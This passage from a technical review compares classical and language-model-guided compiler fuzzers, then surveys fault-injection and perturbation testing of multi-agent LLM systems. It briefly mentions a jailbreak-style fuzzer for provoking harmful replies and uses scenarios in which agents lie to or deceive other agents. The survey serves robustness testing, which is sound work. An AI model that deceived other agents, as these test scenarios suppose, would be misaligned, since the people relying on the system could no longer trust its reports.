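| GCC | 256,300 | 231,500 | 172,800 | 19.3 | 11.0 | 5.7 |
| LLVM | 572,100 | 561,500 | 520,400 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Rustc (Rust) | 267,800 | 238,400 | 200,200 | 15.7 | 3.7 | 0 |

Kitten covered 48.3% more code than Fuzz4All on GCC, 9.9% more on LLVM and 33.8% more on Rustc. But coverage can be a poor guide to how many bugs a fuzzer finds. On LLVM, Kitten covered only 2% more code than Grammarinator but found four times as many bugs.

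Kitten covered 25% more of GCC's front end than Fuzz4All did, although one might expect Fuzz4All's many invalid programs to help it there. Kitten also covered 69% more of the later stages, which optimise the program and produce machine code.

Three runs of each fuzzer are too few for the usual significance test. If the two fuzzers were equally good, there would be 20 equally likely ways to divide the six places in the ranking between them, and in two of these one fuzzer would take the top three. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. With five runs each, it would be 2/252, or 0.008. The small number of runs hardly matters here, because Kitten's worst run beat Fuzz4All's best run by a wide margin on all three compilers.

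The comparison has other, more important limits. Xie and colleagues tested their own tool, Kitten, against someone else's. They note that Fuzz4All found fewer bugs in their tests than in its original evaluation, which gave no time limit for bug-finding and, by their account, reported bugs in C++ instead of C. They counted bugs by grouping crashes with similar call stacks, a method that Klees and colleagues found unreliable, although any error should affect all three fuzzers. Many of the bugs no longer appeared in newer compilers. When Xie and colleagues checked the latest versions for the bugs Kitten had found, they had 35 left to report, and developers had confirmed 17 of those by publication.

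Kitten's longer record is less open to doubt. Over nine months, it found 328 bugs in seven compilers for six languages, and developers confirmed or fixed 310 of them.

The seeds probably account for much of this success. Compiler developers often add a test when they fix a bug, so their test suites contain many programs that once triggered bugs, and Kitten recombines them. In FuzzGPT's results, too, old bugs made better prompts than a general request for strange code. Fuzz4All had only documentation and its model's general knowledge of code, so the comparison cannot separate the value of Kitten's mutations from that of its seeds.

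### Csmith against a small Llama

Csmith suits tasks that need valid programs, though it may be the wrong baseline for finding crashes. One such task is finding code that a compiler fails to make as small as it could. Small code matters on phones and embedded devices. In *Finding Missed Code Size Optimizations in Compilers using LLMs*, Italiano and Cummins (2025) used Meta's Llama 3.1 for this task. They started with a function that just returns zero and had the model make it more complicated one step at a time. Each step followed an instruction drawn at random from a short list, such as "add pointers code" or "make a condition more complicated".

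After each step, a script compiled the program and looked for a suspicious difference in binary size, for instance between two versions of the same compiler. In one case, five steps and a minute of computing produced a function that GCC 15 compiled into a binary 36% larger than GCC 14 did. Because the script compared only sizes and not results, it could tolerate more of the model's mistakes, and it used memory-error and undefined-behaviour detectors to discard most of those it couldn't. The tool took fewer than 150 lines of code and found 24 confirmed bugs.

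Ricardo, Santos Junior and colleagues (2025), in *On the Practicality of LLM-Based Compiler Fuzzing*, asked whether Csmith could do the same job with less computing. They gave each fuzzer three hours and counted code-size regressions, meaning programs for which GCC produced a larger binary when told to save space than when told not to optimise at all. Csmith ran on an ordinary laptop processor. The models ran on an A100, a data-centre GPU. The best of them was the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

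| | Csmith | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 2,063 | 186 |
| Share that compiled | 100% | 56% |
| Programs that compiled | 2,063 | about 104 |
| Share of those with a regression | 4.65% | 4.85% |
| Regressions found | 96 | 5 |

Programs that compiled were about equally likely to show a regression whichever tool generated them. Csmith found more regressions because it generated 11 times as many programs and all of them compiled, which gave it 20 times as many usable tests.

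The choice of classical fuzzer mattered here too. YARPGen, another generator of C programs, produced 2,222 programs in the three hours, only one of which showed a regression. If Ricardo and colleagues had used YARPGen alone, they would have concluded that the model was five times as good as the classical tool.

The result is also weak evidence about larger models. Italiano and Cummins had used the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They tried the 8-billion version during development but dropped it as "impractical" because it corrupted the code so often. In their most similar test, which compared optimisation settings of the same compiler, 93% of the programs produced with the 70-billion version compiled.

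Speed differed even more. The replication's small model took about 58 seconds per program, including compilation, while the original's 70-billion-parameter model took about four seconds to write each mutation. Small models normally run faster than large ones, so the replication probably used its GPU inefficiently. In the original test, the 70-billion-parameter model produced 145 suspicious programs in eight hours, or about 54 per three hours. Csmith's 96 would be less than twice that. The two tests used different thresholds and hardware, so this comparison is rough, but the 20-to-one ratio clearly depends on the set-up.

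Ricardo and colleagues didn't report the regressions to GCC's developers. They warn that many may share a single cause and that some may be deliberate trade-offs, so 96 regressions could amount to far fewer bugs.

They also concede that portability is one advantage of language models. To move from C to Rust and Swift, Italiano and Cummins changed only the starting function, the name of the language in the prompt and the command that runs the compiler. An hour of testing on each language found four bugs in Rust's compiler and one in Swift's. Csmith is tied to C, but Kitten is portable too, since volunteers have published grammars in the format it needs for 297 languages. The model's advantage over Kitten is that it doesn't need a collection of test programs, which a new language may not have. However, the language must be in its training data, and Llama 3.1's data ends in December 2023.

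A model can also reach bugs outside a classical generator's range. One of Italiano and Cummins's programs puts the number 1 in a list from the C++ standard library and adds up the list. Clang reduced the function to a constant, but GCC didn't. Csmith couldn't have generated this program because it doesn't produce calls to that library. This limit comes from Csmith's rules, not from classical fuzzing in general. A mutator like Kitten could produce similar code from seeds that use the library, and could detect the missed optimization with an oracle that compares binary sizes.

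### FunFuzz: a reply with the same rivals

Rodríguez Béjar, Romera Paredes and Hernández-Ramos (2026), in *FUNFUZZ*, compared a new model-guided fuzzer with both Fuzz4All and Kitten. They start from a weakness of Fuzz4All: it uses one prompt for the whole campaign, so the model can settle into writing the same kind of program again and again. FunFuzz instead runs five searches side by side, which its developers call islands:

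1. As in Fuzz4All, a large model condenses the documentation into a prompt. FunFuzz then adds a different instruction for each island, so that one may concentrate on memory allocation and another on error handling.
2. On each island, a smaller model writes programs. FunFuzz scores them by how many lines of the compiler they reach that the island had not reached before.
3. FunFuzz picks a program to use as an example in the island's next prompt. A higher score makes a program more likely to be picked, and this preference grows stronger as the campaign goes on.
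4. Every three hours, the islands with the most coverage pass copies of some of their best programs to the others, which drop their lowest-scoring 30% to make room.

Choosing examples by coverage is a major change from Fuzz4All, which doesn't track coverage. In three-hour tests on GCC, it reached 10% more code than choosing them at random. Runs with 10 or 20 islands covered less code than runs with five, because the islands shared the same GPU and each made less progress.

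Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues ran three 24-hour campaigns per fuzzer on the C compilers of GCC 16 and Clang 23. FunFuzz and Fuzz4All both used the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. Coverage figures are averages over the three campaigns, and bug counts are totals.

| Fuzzer | Programs per run | Validity rate | Lines covered: GCC | Lines covered: Clang | Bugs: GCC | Bugs: Clang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
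| Fuzz4All | 238,222 | 43% | 292,872 | 597,822 | 5 | 14 |
| Kitten | 857,567 | 17% | 316,900 | 620,312 | 9 | 26 |
| FunFuzz | 252,283 | 47% | 329,905 | 634,091 | 14 | 24 |
| FunFuzz with seeds | 479,888 | 43% | 372,275 | 653,402 | 34 | 52 |

In these independent results, Kitten's coverage lead over Fuzz4All is much smaller than in the test by Kitten's developers. It is 8% rather than 48% on GCC, and 4% rather than 10% on Clang. Kitten still found nearly twice as many bugs as Fuzz4All.

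Several differences could have narrowed the gap. Fuzz4All used a different model here and wrote far more programs per day than in its original evaluation. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also cleaned up its output automatically, for example by adding missing references to standard libraries. Kitten's seeds came only from LLVM's test suites, which may have held it back on GCC. Kitten may also be starting to find fewer bugs, as Csmith did. Its developers had already reported 84 bugs in GCC, and compiler developers have fixed many of the bugs it found, so newer compiler versions have fewer left for it to find.

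Without seeds, FunFuzz and Kitten perform similarly. FunFuzz covered 4% more code on GCC and 2% more on Clang. It found five more bugs in GCC but, despite its higher coverage, two fewer in Clang. Differences in bug counts that small could easily be due to chance. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues found that nine of FunFuzz's GCC bugs and eight of Kitten's were still present in a development version.

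The result changed when FunFuzz started from the same seed programs as Kitten. It then found nearly four times as many bugs as Kitten in GCC and twice as many in Clang. Its developers treat this version as an upper bound rather than a fair competitor, because FunFuzz normally needs no seeds. But it is the fairer of the two comparisons for judging what a model adds to a classical fuzzer, because both fuzzers start from the same programs. The budgets were still unequal, since Kitten ran on one laptop while FunFuzz used the same laptop and an A100 GPU. Nobody has shown how many bugs Kitten would find if the money for that GPU were spent on extra processors instead.

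For C++, Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues compared FunFuzz only with Fuzz4All. FunFuzz found 24 bugs in GCC's C++ compiler and 64 in Clang's, while Fuzz4All found 12 and 15. FunFuzz also ran about two and a half times as many programs. At equal numbers of programs, its coverage lead on GCC fell from 31% to 14%. Across all its campaigns in both languages, FunFuzz produced 119 distinct failures. Developers have confirmed 80 of them, and 30 await a verdict.

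FunFuzz casts further doubt on the speeds in the Csmith replication. In FunFuzz's experiments, Fuzz4All wrote about 10,000 programs an hour with a 16-billion-parameter model on an A100, while the replication's 8-billion-parameter Llama wrote 62 an hour on the same type of GPU. The programs and prompts differed, but a factor of 160 suggests that a model-guided fuzzer's speed depends at least as much on how testers run the model as on the model's size.

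### Reasoning models as mutators

Kitten and FunFuzz both generate source code, which language models write well. The case for using a model is weaker on ordinary file formats, where AFL++ is strong. *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that reason step by step could improve AFL++ without fine-tuning. It used four open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3.3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1.

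The model receives an input from AFL++ as hexadecimal text, along with a description of the target library. It is prompted to work out the input's structure, identify the bytes that are safe to change and return a mutated version. AFL++ uses the model's mutations when they are ready and its own the rest of the time.

No model consistently beat AFL++ alone. Lu and colleagues gave the best of the four models three worked examples in its prompt and compared it with AFL++ on six targets. After one hour, the model-guided version was ahead on four targets, but never by more than 0.8 percentage points of branch coverage. After four hours, it was ahead on two. The largest gain was 1.5 points, and the largest loss was 5.3. On the full set of 26 targets, Llama 3.3 with the same prompt beat AFL++ on only three after four hours.

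Slow replies explain part of this. AFL++ can run thousands of inputs per second, while about 35% of the requests to Llama 3.3 timed out. Adding examples to the prompt didn't reliably help. Coverage tended to be lower where the model often repeated the same mutation.

Some of the losses look more like the result of a technical fault than of bad mutations. On the database SQLite, AFL++ alone covered 46% of branches after one hour and 63% after four. With Llama 3.3, coverage was 26.91% after both one hour and four, whatever the prompt. On four other targets, coverage was also constant and well below that of AFL++. AFL++ was supposed to continue with its own mutations whenever the model was late, so even a useless model should have left coverage close to that of AFL++ alone. Something in the combined system seems to have stopped it from making progress, so the results on those targets are weak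 evidence of how well the models mutate files.

The runs were also short, and Klees and colleagues had found that one fuzzer's lead over another can reverse between six and 24 hours. Still, the small gains on the targets that worked are consistent with the results of LLAMAFUZZ, whose fine-tuned model found barely more bugs than AFL++.

### What stronger models might change

None of these comparisons used one of the strongest models of 2026 to write the tests. FunFuzz used GPT-4.1, but only to prepare the prompts. Larger models may write better programs, but they also take longer. In Italiano and Cummins's comparison of optimisation settings, 3.1% of the programs written by the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama were suspicious, compared with 2.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. But the larger model wrote fewer than a third as many programs in eight hours, so it produced only 59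 suspicious ones, while the smaller model produced 145.

If a fuzzer has a model write every test, a stronger model therefore helps only if the gain in test quality outweighs the drop in the number of tests. That may happen when a bug depends on conditions that a weaker model never satisfies, but the compiler comparisons don't show it. Recent models have helped most clearly in tools that use them to reason about one target at a time. Gondar, for example, triggered about five times as many Java vulnerabilities as the classical fuzzer Jazzer at a similar cost.

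### When each side wins

A classical fuzzer is the better choice when the target runs quickly, the tester has a good collection of seeds and a crash is enough to reveal a bug. Compilers with large test suites meet all three conditions, as do programs that read the common file formats AFL++ handles well. Csmith is also still a good choice for finding bugs that make a compiler silently produce wrong code, although LegoFuzz can compete with it there.

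A model is worth using when the tester lacks seeds or rules, for example with a new language or an undocumented library. It also helps when random changes are very unlikely to satisfy the conditions for a bug, as in Gondar's Java programs. In these cases a classical fuzzer may find nothing however long it runs, so its speed doesn't help.

The results support using good seeds and a GPU together when both are available. FunFuzz with Kitten's seeds found 86 bugs in the two C compilers, while Kitten alone found 35 and FunFuzz alone found 38. A tester who can make only one improvement should probably collect better seeds, since this takes little effort and helps either kind of fuzzer.

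Anyone who uses a model to stress-test agents also needs a model-free baseline like Kitten. It could recombine tasks and messages from past runs, including runs that went wrong. Its speed would matter less than in compiler fuzzing, because running the agents would take most of the time. But if the model's perturbations exposed no more failures than the baseline's, the tester would have no reason to pay for the model.

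## Choosing what to disturb in a system of agents

A classical fuzzer usually changes only the input. In a system of agents, a tester can also change instructions, messages, tools and memory while the agents work. The choice of target may matter more than how the tester changes it. *AgentPerturb* (2026) describes tests that disturbed four kinds of information that agents receive, each in three ways. Performance depended more on which information the tests disturbed than on how they corrupted it.

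### Nine things to change

Each target has some counterpart in the testing of ordinary software, though the match is often loose.

| What the tester changes | A valid perturbation | Nearest counterpart in fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Task text | A rewording that leaves the right outcome unchanged, or a new task whose right outcome the tester knows | Mutating a seed |
| An agent's instructions or goals | Instructions that an owner might really write, such as a tighter budget | Running a program with different options |
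| An agent's model and settings | A model or setting that an owner might choose, including an update | Running the same tests on several versions of a program |
| Messages in transit | Anything the channel can do to a message, such as delay, lose or repeat it | Changing one message in a session, as AFLNet does |
| Tool results | A result or error that the tool could return at that moment | Making a call to the operating system fail |
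| Shared memory | An entry that some agent could have written, or a gap that a length limit could cause | Starting a server from altered saved data |
| Speaking order | Any order that the connecting code allows | Reordering messages or threads |
| Agents joining or leaving | A crash, or a newcomer that the system would admit | Stopping or adding a server in a cluster |
| Resources and prices | Values that the rules and the other agents' actions could produce | Setting numbers or memory limits to extreme values |

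Most published tests change messages or tool results, perhaps because a program can intercept both without modifying the agents. Some also remove agents. In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) terminated agents at random while they were building programs with graphical interfaces. MetaGPT, whose agents play the roles in a software company, completed 71% of the tasks when no agents were terminated and 7% when some were. EvoMAC fell from 73% to 48%. The paper's own system, which replaces a lost agent with a new one in the same role, fell from 75% to 71%.

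Tests that add agents or change resources and prices are much harder to find, although both kinds of change are likely in an agent population.

### What makes a change valid

No language standard defines which tests of agents are valid, so testers need a working rule. A reasonable rule is that a test is valid if something in the system's real surroundings could cause the change it makes and the tester can still tell a good outcome from a bad one.

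The second condition corresponds to the ban on undefined behaviour in compiler tests. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) meets it by treating two task descriptions as equivalent if they should leave the system in the same end state, such as the same confirmed flight booking. A program can then check the booking records, whatever steps the agent took. Gupta substituted synonyms, changed date formats and the order of requirements, and added irrelevant details and corrections. With the strongest rewordings, agents based on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 141 of 160 runs, against 155 of 160 with the original wording.

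In some *MAS-FIRE* tests (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026), it is less clear what a good outcome would be. One perturbation adds conflicting requirements to a task, for example that orders over $100 get 10% off but that the discount must not exceed $5. No program can satisfy both literally. An agent might treat the $5 as a cap, ask which rule applies or refuse, and a sensible person might do any of these. With contradictory or vague instructions, MetaGPT completed at most 14% of the tasks it had completed before. Some of the responses counted as failures were probably reasonable.

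*When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026) reports that contradictions and outdated information in a banking task made five systems more cautious and lowered the judged quality of their answers. But caution may be the right response to contradictory information.

The first condition, that something could really cause the change, is a problem for another of Jia and colleagues' tests. In Table-Critic, an application that answers questions about tables, one agent checks another's answers. The researchers told the checker to trust the other agent unconditionally, then put errors into that agent's reasoning. With GPT-5, Table-Critic completed only 6% of the tasks it had completed before. With DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model, it completed 71%, because the checker often ignored its instruction and checked anyway.

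Jia and colleagues conclude that a more capable model can make a system less robust, but a checker that obeys an order not to check is doing what its owner asked. The test is valid if an owner might write that order. Even then, the fault lies in the order, just as the fault lay in the harness when a faulty one made the libaom video encoder crash.

Validity also depends on who owns the agents. In a multi-agent application, one developer writes all the instructions, so an agent that lies to the others may be an unrealistic test. In an agent population, another owner could easily deploy a dishonest agent, so lies are valid messages. Even then, an agent can falsely claim to have paid, but it can't make the payment system confirm a payment that never happened.

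### What replaces the test suite and the grammar

Compiler developers have collected test programs for decades, and much of Kitten's success comes from recombining them. Compiler developers also have a formal grammar for each language. Most agent systems are too new to have a large collection of past failures, and their inputs are mostly natural language, which has no grammar precise enough to generate realistic messages.

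Tools usually come with formal descriptions of their arguments, and sometimes of their results, so ordinary code can produce well-formed variants. The rest of a system's specification is harder to extract. *FLARE* (2026), which presents a fuzzer for multi-agent applications, points out that developers spread it over prompts, agent descriptions, code comments and configuration files.

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest thing to a test suite of real failures. They collected public discussions from 1,774 software projects that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. GPT-4o sorted 57,240 of these discussions and identified 14,829 failures. Two researchers independently labelled a sample of 117 discussions and mostly agreed with each other. About 70% of the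 failures were explicit error messages. Others included wrong results, results in the wrong format, and tools that never responded.

Their tool, MCP-Injector, draws faults at random with roughly the frequencies found in these reports. Two thirds of the faults it draws are error messages that recur on every later call. The researchers warn that this mix probably overstates permanent faults, since developers are more likely to report a problem they can reproduce. The tool also takes only the frequencies from the reports. It imitates a wrong result by substituting words in a correct one, so it doesn't reproduce the specific mistakes in the original incidents. A tester could include them by putting the incident reports into a model's prompt, as FuzzGPT did with old bugs.

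All of this favours using a language model, which can write natural language without a grammar and fit a mistake to its context. In Jia and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini replaced a request for a calculator with one for a web search, and swapped the coordinates of two places. Random word changes would often produce text that an agent could easily recognise as damaged.

Subtle mistakes are worth the effort because agents already cope fairly well with obvious ones. *AgentCheck* (2026) reports tests of five agent set-ups with 12 faults in tool results. On average, the set-ups passed about nine in ten tests in which the tool itself failed, but fewer than half of those in which it returned poor data. *When Tools Fail* (2026) also separates the two kinds, taking explicit errors, such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable", from a fixed list and using a model to write the failures that arrive without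 an error message.

The main argument against using a model to write perturbations is that it can write fluent ones that could never happen. For example, an agent will read a well-written message even if no participant could have sent it. A mistake can also be plausible without being one the tested agent would make. GPT-5-mini wrote the false facts that Jia and colleagues inserted into GPT-5's work, but GPT-5 may rarely make errors of that kind. Models also tend to produce typical cases, as CovRL's developers found.

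Checks can remove some bad perturbations. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), a model wrote 5,673 variants of 100 problems. Automatic checks tested whether each variant kept the quantities needed for the answer, and other checks, some done by models, tested whether it kept the original meaning. Of the variants, 4,473 (79%) passed. That is about twice Fuzz4All's validity rate on GCC, but a model acting as judge may be too lenient, while a compiler applies fixed rules. Checking whether a problem has kept its meaning is also easier than deciding whether an event could occur among several agents.

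### What the fault-injection studies found

Most of the evidence on disturbing agents comes from fault injection, in which testers introduce a known kind of fault into a running system. Unlike a fuzzer, a fault-injection tool usually works through a list of faults and doesn't use the results to choose the next test.

Two more studies concern systems of several agents. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disturbed the messages between agents that handled web, programming and office tasks. AgentChaos, a tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), alters the replies agents receive from the underlying language model, for instance by cutting a reply to 30% of its length. The table compares these two studies with those by Jia, Gupta, Iannillo and their colleagues.

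| Study | Target | Systems and tasks | Runs | Where the faults come from | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Messages | 3 workflows, 3 models, 100 tasks | More than 29,000 | Fixed list | 80% of 15,882 disturbed runs failed |
| AgentChaos | Model replies | 5 systems, 4 models, 7 benchmarks | No total on its project page | Fixed list of 65 | Success rate fell by 1 to 49 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
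| Jia and colleagues | Instructions, task text, plans, memory, tool calls, messages | 3 systems, 2 models, 815 tasks | Roughly 20,000, judging by the task counts | List of 15 types; a model writes the content for 7 | Systems still completed between 0% and over 93% of the tasks they had completed before |
| Gupta | Task text, tool results | 2 kinds of single agent, 2 models, 20 tasks | 1,280 | Random draws from a list for tools; rules and a model for task text | Success rate fell from 97% to 88% with rewordings |
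| Iannillo and colleagues | Tool results | 3 kinds of single agent, 2 models, 25 tasks | 1,350, of which 450 with faults | Random draws from a list, weighted by incident reports | Average score fell from 8.1 to 3.2 out of 10 |

The effects aren't directly comparable, because each study measures success differently and uses its own strength of disturbance. Gupta, for example, made about one in six tool calls fail, while most of MCP-Injector's faults persist once they start.

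The choice of faults to test can reverse a conclusion. Jia and colleagues call communication faults the least destructive kind, because MetaGPT still completed over 93% of its tasks. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, communication faults made 80% of runs fail. Jia and colleagues only repeated or redirected messages, and MetaGPT's code already removes duplicates and ignores messages from irrelevant senders. Zhou and colleagues delayed, removed or altered information that later agents needed.

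Their 80% also depends on a strict definition of success. Some tasks required the final answer to be based on complete evidence, so one run with a correct answer counted as a failure because three pieces of evidence had gone missing along the way. A user who only wanted the answer might not have noticed.

Zhou and colleagues' more useful result is that a loss did more harm when the agent received no further tool results afterwards. In a set of website administration tasks, an agent looked things up repeatedly before passing on its findings. The researchers discarded one of its tool results in each of 110 runs. The agent later received another table of results in 82 runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs without a later table all failed. When the researchers instead discarded the message containing the final findings, all 110 runs failed, because the agent had finished looking things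 up.

Most such runs succeeded when the final findings had a second route. In the "flat" workflow, the agent sends its findings both to a checker and directly to the agent that makes the decision. This workflow succeeded in 53% of all disturbed runs, against about 3% for the two workflows with one route. But the test favoured the flat workflow, because most of the faults affected only one of its two routes. In a follow-up in which the fault affected every route, the flat workflow failed in all 18 runs.

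Incomplete information was especially hard to notice. Among the failures with complete records, 76% of those caused by a partly missing message raised no immediate alarm. When a message with final findings never arrived, every failure raised an immediate alarm. Similarly, according to AgentChaos's release page, shortened replies did the most harm, but automatic diagnosis identified them only 4.3% of the time.

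A tester with a small budget could therefore start with information that is incomplete or wrong but still looks normal. But no ranking of faults holds for every task. In the flat workflow, altered content made 99.6% of the shopping runs fail but only 3.1% of the programming runs. Missing content made 53% of the shopping runs and all of the programming runs fail.

Changing the model usually helped less than changing how the agents were connected. In a matched set of Zhou and colleagues' runs, switching models rescued at most 4.5% of failures, while switching to the flat workflow rescued between 19% and 27%. Iannillo and colleagues found that a 120-billion-parameter model handled tool faults no better than a 20-billion-parameter one. But the choice of model sometimes made a difference. When Jia and colleagues inserted false facts, MetaGPT completed 45% of its earlier tasks with GPT-5 and 23%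 with DeepSeek-V3.

In AgentChaos's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the ranking of systems by robustness changes with the model, although the paper claims that it is the same with all four models. Of the four systems tested on HumanEval, EvoMAC lost the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but the second most with each of the other three models. Only MapCoder, whose agents work one after another in a fixed order, kept the same rank throughout, which was last.

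Two smaller points affect how far any of these numbers can be trusted:

- A planned fault may never occur. In 55 of Iannillo and colleagues' 450 disturbed runs, the agent met no fault, sometimes because it never called a tool. Leaving these runs out raises the drop in score from 60% to 67%.
- A system may fail a task the second time without any fault. Jia and colleagues ran each task once undisturbed and counted how many of the completed tasks survived each fault. Camel, a pair of agents that shop on a simulated website, completed only 33% to 38% of its tasks undisturbed, so some of its successes may have been luck that a second run would not repeat.

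### Model-written faults against listed ones

None of these studies tests whether a model writes better perturbations than those taken from a list or chosen at random. Jia and colleagues use models to create some kinds of faults and ordinary code to create others. A hallucination written by GPT-5-mini did more damage to MetaGPT than a repeated message did, but the kind of fault could explain the whole difference. A search found no studies that give the same agents both model-written perturbations and random or listed ones.

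*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) presents two ways to introduce errors into a system of agents. In the first, a model rewrites an agent's instructions so that the agent makes mistakes. This is convenient, but the researchers couldn't control the number or type of mistakes. An agent told to put syntax errors in 20% of its lines of code might not do so. The second method therefore chooses messages with a set probability and puts errors into a set share of their lines or sentences. The researchers wanted this control so they could measure how the number and type of errors affected the outcome. It matters less when searching for unknown failures.

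A fair comparison would give each method the same tasks, target and number of runs, then remove impossible perturbations and count the distinct failures that remain. Without the removal step, a model could get the highest count by inventing emergencies that could not happen.

### A late payment among five traders

A small invented market shows how much the choice of what to disturb matters. Five agents with different owners trade in rounds. Payments normally arrive immediately, but the payment system can delay one by up to three rounds, though it can't lose it or change the amount. Debts are due at the end of a round, and an agent that can't pay may ask for one more round.

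In round 3, agent A sends 60 coins to B. B has 20 coins and owes C 50 at the end of round 5. C has 10 coins and owes D 40 at the end of round 6. The fifth agent, E, lends coins at interest. A tester wants to see what happens if A's payment is late, and considers three versions:

- Invalid: a model writes a notice from the payment system telling B that the 60 coins are on hold until round 9 for a "compliance review". It reads well, and such things happen at real banks. But this market has no such reviews, and no payment sent in round 3 can arrive after round 6. If B panics and borrows at a high rate, the tester has learned little about how the agents handle real delays.
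- Valid but trivial: the system holds the payment for one round. B has 80 coins in round 4 and pays C on time. Nothing changes for anyone.
- Valid and informative: the system holds the payment for three rounds. At the end of round 5, B is 30 coins short. If C agrees to wait one round, A's 60 coins arrive in round 6, B pays C 50, and C pays D 40. Nobody has to borrow. If C refuses and B defaults, C can't pay D without a loan either, and one late payment has caused trouble for three agents.

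In the third version, the agents can reach a good outcome by telling each other about the delay, so the tester can judge how well they do. The only difference from the second version is that the delay runs past a deadline that another debt depends on.

The invalid notice would become valid if A sent the same words as an excuse, because A could lie about why its payment is late. The test would then show whether B believes the excuse.

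Random choice would eventually find the informative version. If a run contains 40 payments and each can be one, two or three rounds late, there are 120 possible delays, so if only this one matters, a random test has a 1 in 120 chance of picking it. Ordinary code could find it much faster by comparing balances with due dates. A model would be more useful if C's need for the money appeared only in the conversation, for example as a promise to D. Whether code or a model chooses the delay, ordinary code can check that the sender and amount are unchanged and that the delay is at most three rounds.

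The tester also has to compare disturbed runs with undisturbed ones. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, delayed one message by a second in ChatDev, an application whose agents write software together. They ran 30 tasks five times each with and without the delay. Runs with the delay were 59 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was only 6.6 seconds, so a few very long runs account for most of the average. The researchers attribute the slowdown to knock-on effects among the agents. But ChatDev's runs can vary in length anyway, and a one-second delay doesn't change the message, so some of the 59 seconds may be due to chance.

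## Measuring new behaviour and recognising failure among agents

Once a tester has chosen what to disturb, the fuzzer still has to detect new behaviour and determine whether the run went wrong. Code coverage is little help in detecting new behaviour, because the same message-passing code runs whatever the agents say. A fuzzer that tracked only which lines of code ran could mistake a run in which two traders cheat a third for a repeat of an honest run, and discard it.

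Traditional code coverage has some use in testing language-model agents, because the code around them has branches that depend on a model's reply. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) says such coverage doesn't apply to these agents, which is slightly too strong, and suggests counting groups of similar behaviours or known kinds of failure instead. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) measured how well tests covered such branches. Of 98 conditions that control how agents work together, the tests tried every outcome of only 14 and never reached 62. For error recovery, they fully covered nine of 51. Code coverage can reveal these gaps, but it can't show whether the agents behave sensibly when a test does reach those branches.

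### FLARE: coverage of behaviours instead of lines

The closest published transfer of coverage-guided fuzzing to agents is *FLARE*, from April 2026. The tool tests multi-agent applications that use AutoGen, a Microsoft framework. One of these is ShortsMaker, in which a script writer, a voice actor, a graphic designer and a director turn a description into a short video. FLARE works as follows, with GPT-4.1 in all the model's roles:

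1. A model reads the application's source code, including the agents' prompts, and writes a specification. It covers how the agents depend on each other, how a run should end, what each agent should do and how it should use its tools. In ShortsMaker, the director should make the video once the sound and pictures are ready, and then end the run.
2. A model lists the behaviours that a run could show. These include each agent's normal tasks and three anomalies: producing nothing valid for three turns, carrying on after the run should have ended, and drifting away from the assigned task. The model also lists the legal speaking orders. ShortsMaker has one if the order is fixed, and two if the voice actor and the designer can swap places.
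3. A model writes the opening tasks. Each seed combines a task with the agents' default settings and speaking order.
4. FLARE picks a seed and mutates it at random. It may change one agent's temperature (how random its word choice is), its model family or both. If the application has no fixed speaking order, FLARE may also shuffle the initial one.
5. A model reads the log of the run and matches it to the listed behaviours and orders. If the run adds to the total covered, FLARE becomes more likely to pick that seed and that kind of mutation again. Otherwise it becomes less likely to.
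6. When the time is up, one model compares each log with the specification and reports violations, and a second model checks the reports. They confer until they agree or reach a limit on rounds.

In ShortsMaker, FLARE exposed a run that never ends. The application's settings don't allow any agent to speak twice in a row, but after making the video, the director has to speak again to end the run. The agents therefore loop without crashing.

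FLARE never mutates the text of the task, because a different task could have a different correct outcome, and the specification would then no longer apply. Its search varies the agents' settings on a small set of tasks. It could vary the text too if it used rewordings that preserve the correct end state, like those Gupta used.

### Results on 16 small applications

FLARE's evaluation used 16 open-source applications of 80 to 550 lines each and compared it with three other tools. Two were classical Python fuzzers, PythonFuzz and Frelatage. The third was LLM-Fuzzer, a tool for provoking harmful replies, which was adapted to vary the user's request. FLARE covered 96.9% of the legal speaking orders (inter-agent coverage), and the best rival covered 87.4%. For the behaviours of single agents (intra-agent coverage), the figures were 91.1% and 90.1%.

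FLARE reported 56 agent-specific failures and five crashes. The abstract and detailed results both give the figure of 56, but the introduction gives 61. In one agent-specific failure, an agent told to analyse property listings in Rome analysed Milan instead. The other tools reported only crashes, with six for LLM-Fuzzer, four for Frelatage and two for PythonFuzz.

This comparison doesn't show that FLARE's search is better, because the other methods had an oracle only for crashes. FLARE's two judging models could have checked the other methods' logs too, but the paper reports no such test. It also reports no test of FLARE without coverage feedback, so the feedback may have contributed little.

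The feedback could also add little, because FLARE and LLM-Fuzzer both reached every normal behaviour in all 16 applications and missed only some of the anomalies. In Game Creator and Workflow Designer, all four tools covered every line, branch and legal speaking order, even PythonFuzz, which only scrambles bytes. The table gives intra-agent coverage for four of the applications, with anomalies included.

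| Application | FLARE | LLM-Fuzzer | Frelatage | PythonFuzz | Agent-specific failures FLARE reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow Designer | 100% | 93.3% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 5 |
| Game Creator | 100% | 90.9% | 100% | 87.5% | 0 |
| ShortsMaker | 85.7% | 85.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 4 |
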